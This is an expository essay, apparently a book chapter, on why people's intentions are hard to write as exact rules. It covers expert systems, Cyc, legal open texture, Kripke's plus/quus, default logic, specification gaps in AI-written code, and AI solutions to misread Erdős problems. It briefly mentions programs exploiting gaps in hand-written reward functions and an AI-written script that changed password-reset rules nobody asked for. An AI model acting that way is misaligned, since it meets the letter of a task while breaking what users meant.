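In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to get experts' rules out of them by building expert systems, which are programs that apply a large collection of hand-written rules, mostly of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert about real cases and inferred rules from those examples that seemed to give the expert's answers. The engineer then ran the program on new cases and went back to the expert whenever the output looked wrong.

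Some of these systems were very good. MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, used roughly 500 rules to recommend treatment for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care, mainly for reasons other than the quality of its advice. XCON, which checked and completed customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, did go into daily use. By 1986 it had about 2,500 rules, had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and was saving an estimated $25 million a year.

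Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this research at Stanford, called the difficulty of getting the rules the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *The Fifth Generation*, his 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, describes what happens when an engineer shows experts a rule based on their own answers. They agree that it is true, but add that after enough cases you find that it isn't, and the knowledge could turn into ten thousand special cases. We would expect this if the experts' original explanation was only a plausible summary of what they do. They can still tell when the rule has given a wrong answer, so the engineer can keep correcting it, but nobody knows how many more corrections it needs.

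XCON had an advantage here, because engineers had designed the parts and largely knew which ones worked together. Hand-written rules still work well in such areas. Programs that calculate income tax or check a payroll follow rules that people have already written down, and a programmer who is unsure about a case can often look it up.

### Cyc

Common sense is at the other extreme, since nobody designed it and no manual describes it. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense down. His staff entered facts and rules in a formal language, including ones too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that dead people stay dead. Lenat hoped that once Cyc contained enough of them, it could learn the rest from ordinary text, mostly without human help.

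In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and facts, nearly a hundred times the estimate, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the cost at around $200 million.

Some of the growth came from the need to handle context. A sensible person would say both "Vampires do not exist" and "Dracula is a vampire", but a program that reasons logically from the two statements reaches a contradiction. Cyc's staff therefore divided the knowledge into thousands of internally consistent "microtheories", so that one could cover the real world and another Bram Stoker's novel. Someone then has to formalise when each microtheory applies, which people normally judge without noticing. Ryle's weak chess player, who knows plenty of maxims but has trouble telling which one fits,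 has the same problem.

Cyc produced useful software. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to turn researchers' questions about heart patients into database searches. Cyc could also show each step of its reasoning, which is hard to get from a program that learned from examples. But it never became able to pick up most new knowledge by reading, and it never came close to ordinary human common sense. Forty years of skilled and patient work wasn't enough, and the people doing it couldn't predict how much they would need even to within a factor of fifty. This doesn't prove that nobody could write common sense down, since Lenat could always reply that the project needed more rules.

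### Polanyi's paradox

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. He argued that programmers can't automate a task that nobody knows how to describe. Book-keeping and repetitive factory work follow explicit procedures, so computers and machines replaced many of the people who did them. But people can't fully explain how they use judgement to manage a team, or sight and dexterity to clean a hotel room. This helps explain why employment grew in highly paid and poorly paid work but shrank in middle-paid work.

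Autor knew that machine learning might offer a way around the problem, but was cautious about how far it would go. His examples of tacit skill were breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph, and thinking of a hypothesis to explain something poorly understood. AI systems now do the last three, often well, but robots that could break an egg in an unfamiliar kitchen have been slower to arrive. The paradox still explains well what happened when programmers had to write every rule themselves, but we can no longer use it to predict which tasks are safe from automation.

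There is some evidence that AI can pass tacit skill from one worker to another. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents as their company introduced a program that suggested replies (*Generative AI at Work*, 2023). The program had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents. With it, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced gained very little. The researchers suggest that the program spread what the best agents did, though nobody had asked those agents to explain it.

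### Rules that someone else can write down

Participants in the grammar experiments couldn't state the grammar, although the experimenter had already drawn all of it in a small diagram. Perruchet and Pacteau could also write down a good approximation of the cruder rule that people were actually using, which they found by testing people, without asking anyone for the rule.

Polanyi's own example of cycling works the same way. Riders who start to tip over steer towards the side they are falling to, and Polanyi gives a formula for the curve that they need:

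r ∝ v² / α

Here *r* is the radius of the curve, *v* the speed and α the angle of imbalance. The rider needs a curve with four times the radius at twice the speed, and half the radius at twice the angle. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and Polanyi points out that learning it wouldn't help a beginner stay upright. But the rule is exact, and an engineer building a self-balancing bicycle could use it.

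Sometimes an observer can put part of someone else's skill into words just by watching closely. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita was trying to build a home bread-making machine and couldn't get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, became an apprentice to the head baker of a hotel in Osaka and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After another year of work, the engineers had a prototype that did the same. The twist is only a small part of what a baker knows.

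Ryle accepted this possibility. He wrote that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why people with a skill tend to succeed. So people's inability to state their own rule shows that asking them is a poor way to get it, but is not enough to support Geirhos and colleagues' claim that most intended solutions are impossible to formalise. Showing that no rule exists would take a different kind of argument, such as Wittgenstein's suggestion that a word like "game" has no fixed boundary for a rule to capture.

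## Is there a complete rule to write down?

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone asking a friend to show the children a game. The friend teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first person objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. The objection is sincere, and most parents would share it, even if he hadn't thought of ruling out dice when he made the request.

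The request may have contained an unspoken ban on gambling, which a more careful speaker would have spelled out. In *No Vehicles in the Park*, Schlag (1999) calls the search for such unspoken content "interpretation as retrieval", because the interpreter is trying to recover a meaning that is already there. Or the speaker may not have decided whether gambling was allowed until the dice came out. Better questions or a sharper observer might recover a hidden rule, but if the rule was never complete, some cases have no answer to recover and somebody has to decide them.

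### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that most words for things in the world are incomplete in this way, and he called this incompleteness open texture. Suppose the animal next door looks and behaves like a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Or suppose a substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. The way we use "cat" and "gold" doesn't settle whether the animal is still a cat or the substance is gold, because nobody has ever needed to decide.

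Open texture is different from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already disagree about which shades it covers, and a paint manufacturer could end the disagreement with a more exact rule. Hardly anyone disagrees about what is gold, but Waismann thought that however many tests we put in the definition, something could still turn up that made us doubt whether to call it gold. He contrasted this with geometry, where the lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely.

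A chemist could reply that anything with 79 protons in its nucleus is gold, whatever it gives off. That settles the case, but only because the chemist has decided that the number of protons matters more than any other property.

### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers meet real versions of Waismann's fanciful examples. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". In those cases, judges have to consider what the law ought to be.

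Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks the example almost certainly came from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case about a stolen aeroplane. A federal law made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. Its drafters had tried to be thorough, listing cars, trucks and motorcycles and then adding any other self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. An aeroplane seems to fit that description. But the Supreme Court decided that the law didn't cover aeroplanes, because "vehicle" in everyday speech suggests something that moves on land. Aeroplanes were familiar when Congress passed the law in 1919, but there is no sign that anyone considered whether to include them.

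Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on purpose. His example is a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep out a memorial. In Fuller's view, an ordinary car seems an easy case only because we can see "without thinking" that it would have to stay out whether the rule was meant to protect quiet or safety.

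Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning falls asleep sitting upright. Another man brings a blanket and pillow and lies down for the night, but an officer arrests him while he is still awake. Only the passenger slept, yet a judge who thought about the law's purpose might well fine the other man and let the passenger go.

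Schauer answers that the memorial is a puzzle only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule forbade it. So the words must mean something to us before we ask what they are for. Without shared meanings, we couldn't understand sentences we had never heard before.

Hart seems to be right about what the words cover, and Fuller about what the people who made the rule would want. Someone programming an automatic gate for the park would need to know what those people want, but adding the rule's purpose to the program creates the same difficulty. The programmer would have to decide, for example, whether the chime of an ice-cream van spoils the quiet. An ambulance is loud and could hit somebody, but nearly everyone would let it in.

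Hart took this further in his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, which borrows Waismann's term. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are unsettled as well as their words. A council that wants a quiet park may never have thought about electric toy cars. When a child turns up with one, the council has to decide how much quiet it would give up for the child's enjoyment, and that decision makes its aim more definite. If Hart is right, a rule's purpose has gaps too, so we can't always use it to fill the gaps in the rule.

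### What people say when wording and purpose conflict

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested whether people go by a rule's wording or its purpose. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who had banned dogs after one ran around, jumped and barked. The owner's stated aim was to prevent nuisance to customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases and rated from 1 to 7 whether the thing in question was a dog and whether it bothered other customers.

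| Brought into the restaurant | Said it broke the rule | "Was a dog" (average) | "Bothered customers" (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a realistic pig costume | 98% | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Badly behaved dog | 96% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Quiet dog in a handbag | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Stuffed dog | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

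The rule's wording and purpose both helped to predict people's answers, but they can't explain the answers about the guide dog. People thought it was at least as clearly a dog as the one in the handbag, and about equally unlikely to bother anyone, yet only half as many said that it broke the rule. Presumably they were thinking of the customer who needed it. Neither the owner's rule nor its stated purpose covers that need, so a program given both would still treat the two dogs alike.

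The second study used four rules, which banned shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and phones in class. Some cases broke only a rule's wording, such as wearing brand-new shoes in a house where the owner wants clean floors, and others broke only its purpose, such as walking in with muddy bare feet. The 200 volunteers said the rule had been broken in 62% of the wording-only cases and 22% of the purpose-only cases. Those with legal training gave similar answers (58% and 25%). The vehicle rule was the only exception to this pattern, probably because the case involved a toy car, which most people didn't count as a vehicle.

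These results favour Hart, but a later study with 364 people makes them harder to interpret. Participants again used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. When the researchers didn't ask about blame, wording-only and purpose-only cases both averaged about 3.5. When participants also had to say whether the person was morally to blame, the average rose to 4.6 for wording-only cases and stayed at 3.5 for purpose-only cases. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who have already given their view on blame take "broke the rule" in a narrower sense. If asking about blame can change the ratings, it is hard to tell which ratings reflect the rule that people had in mind. Most of the participants were Brazilian, and people elsewhere may balance wording and purpose differently.

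### How much people disagree

Disagreement about the vehicle rule starts with the word "vehicle". Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public to classify 25 things. About a third of each group, chosen at random, were asked only whether each thing was a vehicle. In all three groups, they split about evenly over a canoe. Legal training made little difference, so experts don't seem to know an answer that other people have missed.

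The other participants saw a made-up word, "ailac", in place of "vehicle", and had to classify the same things using written evidence about the word. Some got a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something", with "an agent of transmission" as a second sense. Others got a list of the words that most often appear near "vehicle" in news reports, and some example sentences. Nearly every judge with the definition counted canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes as ailacs, but almost none of the judges with the news data did. Most people with the definition also included a baby carrier worn on the shoulders, which people relying on their own sense of "vehicle" generally reject. Every judge who saw the ordinary word called a bus a vehicle, but only 68% of the judges with the news data counted it as an ailac.

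So people knew things about "vehicle" that neither written source gave them, which is evidence of hidden knowledge. The even split over the canoe looks more like a real gap. Lee and Mouritsen, who advocate using language data in court, object that the survey ignored the context of a sentence and a situation. Their objection is fair in the case of the park, since Tobia asked what a vehicle is, not what the rule forbids, and someone who calls a canoe a vehicle might still allow it on the lake.

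In an online game by David Turner, players get the rule and instructions on how to interpret it, then say whether a series of cases break it. Luu analysed answers from 36,902 players, mostly readers of the technology forum Hacker News, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* and found 9,432 different sets of answers. Only 11.7% of players gave the most popular set, though the top comment on the forum called the answers "crystal-clear". The second and third most popular sets differed only over a broken-down wartime tank in a memorial, a case very close to Fuller's truck.

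These numbers make the disagreement look worse than it is, because two people count as agreeing only if they give the same answer to every question. If a game had 25 yes-or-no questions and 90% of people gave the majority answer to each, independently of their other answers, only about 7% would give the majority answer every time. But a complete rule has to get every answer right, so agreement on most cases isn't enough to write one down.

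### Plus and quus

Wittgenstein also raised a more radical doubt about rules that seem to have no gaps. In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he understood the instruction as we would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000", which also fits every example he had seen.

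Saul Kripke turned this into a step-by-step argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Ruth has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. We ask her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic says that if she wants to use "plus" as she used it in the past, she should answer 5. According to the sceptic, she has always meant "quus" by it:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

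x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, and the same would be true of any finite list of answers if quus were redefined to match. So what makes it true that she meant plus?

Ruth might say she was following a more basic rule. To add *x* and *y*, she counts out *x* marbles, then *y* marbles, puts them together and counts the whole heap. But she has counted only a finite number of heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 if the heap was made by joining two others and one of them had at least 57 marbles, and otherwise gives the same result as counting. Any further rule she offers will be in words or symbols that she has also used only a finite number of times. A picture in her mind wouldn't help either, because there is more than one way to apply a picture.

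The argument resembles Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle about which patterns we may project from past observations. But Kripke's sceptic lets us know everything Ruth has ever done or thought, and says we still wouldn't find a fact that makes her rule plus. So the question isn't how someone else could work out her rule.

### What an intention might consist in

An obvious reply is that Ruth meant plus because she would have answered 125 if asked. On this dispositional view, a person's intention is how they are inclined to respond, even to cases they have never considered. This explains why the man's request in Wittgenstein's dice example already excluded gambling. He hadn't thought about gambling, but he would have said no if his friend had asked beforehand.

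Kripke has three objections. People's dispositions are finite, and some numbers are so long that Ruth would die before she finished reading them. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and we don't want to say that those answers are right by her own rule. Finally, a rule is supposed to determine what she *should* answer, but a disposition only determines what she *will* answer.

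Defenders usually appeal to how Ruth would respond under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory and no slips. Kripke replies that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do, and that if we define the ideal conditions as those in which she gives the correct sum, we have assumed what we were trying to explain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that scientists idealise all the time. The ideal gas law is useful although no gas is ideal and nobody can say everything that would be true if one were. That seems a reasonable defence against the objection about very large numbers, but it does less to show how we can identify Ruth's mistakes without already knowing which rule she is following.

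Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact about Ruth alone. On this communal view, we say that she means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough, and we stop saying it if she keeps giving answers like 5. Her having an intention consists in other people being entitled to treat her as following the rule, to rely on her answers and to correct them. This makes sense of mistakes, because other people can catch them. But a community's answers are finite too, and everyone in it might make the same mistake. It isn't clear that the communal view lets us say that they all got the sum wrong. Many scholars also think that Kripke misread Wittgenstein, who goes on to say that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, because there is a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it.

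The two views suggest different ways to find out what somebody wants from a program. On the dispositional view, we should ask the person about new cases, under conditions where they are likely to answer well. If their answer depends on an incidental detail of the question, as with the question about blame, they may not have had a definite intention. On the communal view, we should look at what other competent people would accept. If half of them say yes to the canoe and half say no, the question has no settled answer.

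Neither view makes it any harder to write down addition. Two lines are enough to define it for every pair of whole numbers from zero up:

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

A sceptic can reinterpret these symbols too, but programmers still build calculators. The argument applies equally to sums and cows, so it can't explain why sums are easy to formalise and cows aren't. It does show that the symbols don't determine which rule is intended. If a machine outputs 5, we need to know what its designer wanted to tell whether it is a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine.

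### Exceptions to everyday rules

The computer scientist John McCarthy ran into a more practical difficulty when he tried to give machines common sense. In *Circumscription* (1980), he discusses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines someone proposing that they walk to a bridge upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If we add that there is no bridge, the same person suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse.

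A rule that people can cross a river by boat has a similar problem. It needs an exception for boats that leak, another for missing oars, and another for oars that don't fit the rowlocks. We can always think of one more exception, so a program that had to check them all would never start the crossing. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

Alan Turing accepted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that nobody could write rules of conduct to cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights. We might have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a fault could make both lights appear together. Stopping is probably safest, but Turing added that this decision could cause further difficulty later.

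Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, lets a program use rules without first checking for every exception. A default has three parts:

A : B / C

Under a rule written "A : B / C", a program may conclude C if A is known and B is consistent with everything else the program accepts. With "it's a bird : it flies / it flies", the program concludes that a bird called Tweety flies. If we then add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, the program withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic can't do this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion that already followed.

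We can write Turing's traffic rules in this form:

red light : stop / stop

green light : go / go

We also have to tell the program that it can't both stop and go. This causes no difficulty when only one light shows. When both show, applying either default blocks the other. Default logic therefore gives two acceptable sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions, and doesn't determine which one to use. Someone can add a rule that red takes priority, but they must first decide that it should.

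Default logic also doesn't identify which facts are exceptions. Unless someone has specified that a hole in a boat matters, adding the hole to the program's facts won't change its conclusion. Even a short list of sensible defaults can lead to a conclusion that nobody intended. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. The program has a default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. People conclude that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, but the logic also allows an extension in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Other researchers found ways to exclude this extension, but they did so after seeing that its conclusion was wrong.

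### Impossible or just unfinished?

The qualification problem makes writing a rule open-ended work, as Cyc's staff found, because the list of exceptions has no natural end. But it doesn't show that any particular exception can't be written down. Each one is easy enough to add once someone has thought of it, and a rule that lacks the strangest ones may still work almost all the time.

Open texture supports the stronger conclusion that no exact rule can match what people already meant in every conceivable case. If a council never had a view about electric toy cars, there is no view for a rule to match. The council could still pass an exact rule that covered every case, perhaps by banning anything with wheels. But that rule would contain decisions the council hadn't made before, and it might regret some of them, such as the exclusion of wheelchairs.

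How much this matters depends on how often the unsettled cases come up. A program that recognises cats in photographs will probably never be given an unsettled case such as a cat that has come back from the dead. People agree about nearly all the pictures it will be given, so the program must be hard to write mainly because we have knowledge that we can't state. Neither open texture nor quus shows that such knowledge is impossible to formalise. A program that removes abusive posts or marks essays has to handle disputed cases every day, and some of them may have no answer until somebody chooses one.

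Turing also distinguished rules of conduct, which are instructions people can follow, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which describe what people in fact do, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The lack of complete rules of conduct doesn't imply that there are no complete laws of behaviour. A perfect simulation of someone's brain would be an exact rule for predicting their verdicts, including the one on the canoe. But it would also reproduce their slips and the way their answers change with the question, so they might not accept it as a statement of what they intended.

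Turing added that failing to find such laws wouldn't prove there were none. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. The program followed a complete rule, which he knew, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number they hadn't tried.

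## How do exact specifications miss what was meant?

For some tasks, people can write down everything they want from the result. A program that sorts a list of numbers is correct if its output always meets two conditions:

1. No number is smaller than the one before it.
2. Each number appears exactly as often as it does in the input.

A sorting program's output must be in order and contain exactly the same numbers as the input. If the input is 3, 1, 2, only 1, 2, 3 meets both conditions. The second condition is easy to forget because nobody who asks for a sorted list imagines that the numbers might change. Without it, the program could return 7, 8, 9. It could also return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. Programmers leave similar gaps when they write a reward function by hand to score what a learning program does.

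Sorting is easy to specify because both conditions use ideas that already have exact definitions, such as "smaller than". We also don't need to know how to sort a list, since checking the result is a separate and simpler job. For a list of numbers, the two conditions leave only one acceptable output. For other lists, they may not be enough. A shop that sorts its orders by date may want orders from the same day to stay in the sequence in which they arrived, which neither condition requires. With a list of words, somebody has to decide whether "Zebra" comes before "apple", as it does if the computer puts all capital letters first.

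### Two ways to remove duplicates

Software developers often find that a program does not do what the user meant. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls this difference the intent gap. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, and the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or drop every number that appears more than once (1, 3, 4). AI models typically write the first program, and a user who wanted the second may not notice.

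Lahiri suggests specifying the second meaning with a formal condition in two parts. Every number in the output must appear exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input must be in the output. This rules out 1, 2, 3, 4, because 2 appears twice in the input. But it allows 1, 1, 3, 4, even though the program is supposed to remove duplicates, because neither part limits how often a number appears in the output. A third part would fix this, but like the second condition for sorting, it is easy to leave out because it is so obvious.

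Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts every correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. The condition for removing duplicates is sound but incomplete, because it accepts some incorrect results.

Experts can miss this kind of gap too. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Every element of the result had to be in both lists, and no element could appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but an empty list satisfies it whatever the input. The mistake was in a single arrow:

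x is in the result ⇒ x is in both lists (original)

x is in the result ⇔ x is in both lists (corrected)

The original keeps wrong elements out of the result. The corrected version also requires the program to include all the right ones.

An automated check found the mistake by altering correct results and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. For example, the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] have 2 and 3 in common. The original specification rejects [2, 3, 4] and [2, 3, 3] but wrongly accepts [2] and the empty list. The proportion of altered results that a specification rejects measures its completeness. In the full evaluation, the automated checks found three specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

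The check has to start from results that somebody knows to be correct. A user who wanted 2 to appear twice when both lists contain it twice would start from different results, and the corrected specification would then be unsound. Lahiri therefore says only the user can settle whether a specification is right. An incomplete specification can still be useful. Conditions that language models wrote for a collection of Java projects caught about one in eight of the real bugs.

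### Conditions nobody thinks to state

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the user's intent as the set *U* of all programs the user would accept. The programs that satisfy a specification form another set, *S*. In Lahiri's terms, the specification is sound if *S* includes all of *U*, and complete if *S* includes nothing outside *U*. A perfect specification would make the two sets identical.

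A computer can test whether a program belongs to *S*, but nobody can directly test whether it belongs to *U* if the user can't read code. Councilman and colleagues expect *S* to be larger than *U* even when the description is good. For example, someone who asks for a program to "create a file at /some/path" hasn't said what the file should contain, who should own it or who may read it. The user may have views on some of these and not have considered others.

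In another task, a language model had to write a program that locked a user's password. One program did this by editing the file in which Linux stores encrypted passwords, but it also changed the rules for when the user would have to reset the password, which nobody had asked for. Most requests come with an unspoken condition to leave everything else alone. This condition is hard to make exact because almost any program changes something else, such as a log file, and users don't mind most of these changes.

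Councilman and colleagues' system, Astrogator, translates a user's request into a formal language that reads much like English. The user confirms the translation, and the system then checks the generated code against it. On 21 tasks in Ansible, a language for managing computers, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and caught incorrect code in 92%. The user still has to notice any condition missing from the translation, which is harder than noticing a wrong one.

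### Asking about cases

A system called TiCoder avoids some of this difficulty by having users judge particular cases. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests. TiCoder finds tests on which the candidates disagree and shows them to the user, who says whether the stated output is right. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, a test might state that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no rules out every candidate that keeps repeated elements, without having had to think about repeats beforehand.

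*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) tested how TiCoder affected the accuracy, speed and mental effort of developers judging AI-written code. According to Lahiri, 15 professional developers took part, and TiCoder raised the share of code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. They also found the work less demanding. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the improvement was large. The result fits the grammar experiments, where people knew more than they could put into a rule and showed it when researchers asked about specific strings.

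TiCoder's tests help users in the same way that proposing 1, 2, 10 would have helped Wason's students, because the answer separates rules that agree on the more obvious cases. But TiCoder can separate only the candidates it has. If they all rest on the same wrong assumption, they will give the same output wherever that assumption matters, so no test will reveal it to the user. Generating enough different candidates also takes a lot of computation for large programs.

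### Right answers to the wrong problems

Mathematicians define their terms far more carefully than people who ask for software, so we might expect them to have less trouble specifying what they mean. The problems of Paul Erdős are a good test. Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand of them across his papers, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematical research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the website then listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia's checker marked 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

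| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

About four in five of the correct answers did not answer the question that was meant. Usually, this was because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning, such as "complete", which can have a strong or a weak sense. The website explains which meaning it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia these explanations. In other cases, someone, sometimes Erdős himself, had copied the problem wrongly or left out a condition.

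A misreading or a missing condition often makes a problem easy, while Aletheia probably won't solve one that is hard when read as Erdős meant it. Solved problems will therefore include a disproportionate number of flawed or misread ones, so the result doesn't mean that four in five of all 700 problems are badly worded. The fifty are only 7% of the total, and many of them were clear to anyone who knew the website's conventions.

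### Problem 75

One of these problems was flawed even though the website had copied Erdős's words accurately. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, with lines joining some pairs of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no two joined by a line have the same colour. An infinite graph can need infinitely many colours, and ℵ₁ (aleph-one) is the next size of infinity after that of the whole numbers. An independent set is a set of vertices with no lines between them.

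Problem 75 asked whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which, for every ε > 0 and all large enough *n*, any *n* vertices include an independent set of more than *n*^(1−ε) vertices. Such a graph would need uncountably many colours, yet every large finite part of it would contain a large group of vertices with no lines between them.

Aletheia's answer was yes, and the argument has four steps:

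1. A 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson shows that a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁ even though its finite parts need more colours only very slowly as they grow. In particular, we can choose a graph in which any part that needs *k* colours (three or more) has at least 2^(2^(*k*−3)) vertices.
2. It follows that a part with *n* vertices needs at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours.
3. Vertices of the same colour have no lines between them, so the most common colour gives an independent set of at least *n* / (log₂ log₂ *n* + 3).
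4. Dividing by log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 eventually makes less difference than dividing by *n*^ε, so this is larger than *n*^(1−ε) once *n* is large enough.

A part with a million vertices, for example, needs at most seven colours, so it has an independent set of more than 140,000.

The argument is correct and nontrivial, but Feng and colleagues learned from outside experts that Erdős had meant to ask about a graph that also has only ℵ₁ vertices. He had included this condition in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and in one of two papers from 1995. The website had used the other 1995 paper, which omitted it.

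Another DeepMind model had solved a stronger version of the problem, and its solution shows why the condition matters. Each vertex of its graph is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* comes before *y* in a very long ordered list, and lines join pairs of the form (*x*, *y*) and (*y*, *z*). If we toss a coin for each item in any *n* of these vertices, on average a quarter of the vertices will have heads for the first item and tails for the second. No line can join two of these, because the item they shared would have to be both heads and tails. So any *n* vertices include an independent set of at least *n*/4, much more than the original problem required.

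However, the proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra axiom about the sizes of infinite sets. Under that assumption, a list of only ℵ₁ items would produce a graph that needs no more colours than there are whole numbers. The list has to be longer for the chromatic number to reach ℵ₁, so the graph has more vertices than Erdős meant to allow. The experts knew his intended limit from his other writing, and nothing in the model's mathematics could have revealed it.

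### Problems 124 and 728

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right before anyone got too excited. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Erdős had printed in two fairly obscure collections. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version in the original paper. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem in the collections, but called this speculation.

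Erdős Problem 728 is to find how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Without further conditions, the problem has a silly answer. If *b* equals *n*, both expressions are *a*! *n*!, and *a* + *b* − *n* is just *a*, which can be as large as we like. Erdős must have had some restriction in mind, but the printed wording didn't make it clear.

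Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes how people settled on a reading of the problem. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had produced for one reading. Participants in the website's forum discussed what Erdős had probably meant and decided that the proof was only a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to work on the version they had agreed on, in which *a* + *b* − *n* has to lie between two multiples of log *n*. Aristotle had a formal proof of it by 6 January. This process seems close to the communal view of intention, since the problem became what informed people would accept as the problem. The participants needed to see a solution to the wrong version before they made the intended one precise.

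### 291 misformalisations

Mathematicians have been trying to find mistakes in the formal statements of problems before anyone solves them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations, which are formal statements that don't capture the intended meaning of the informal original.

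| Level | Fixed | Example |
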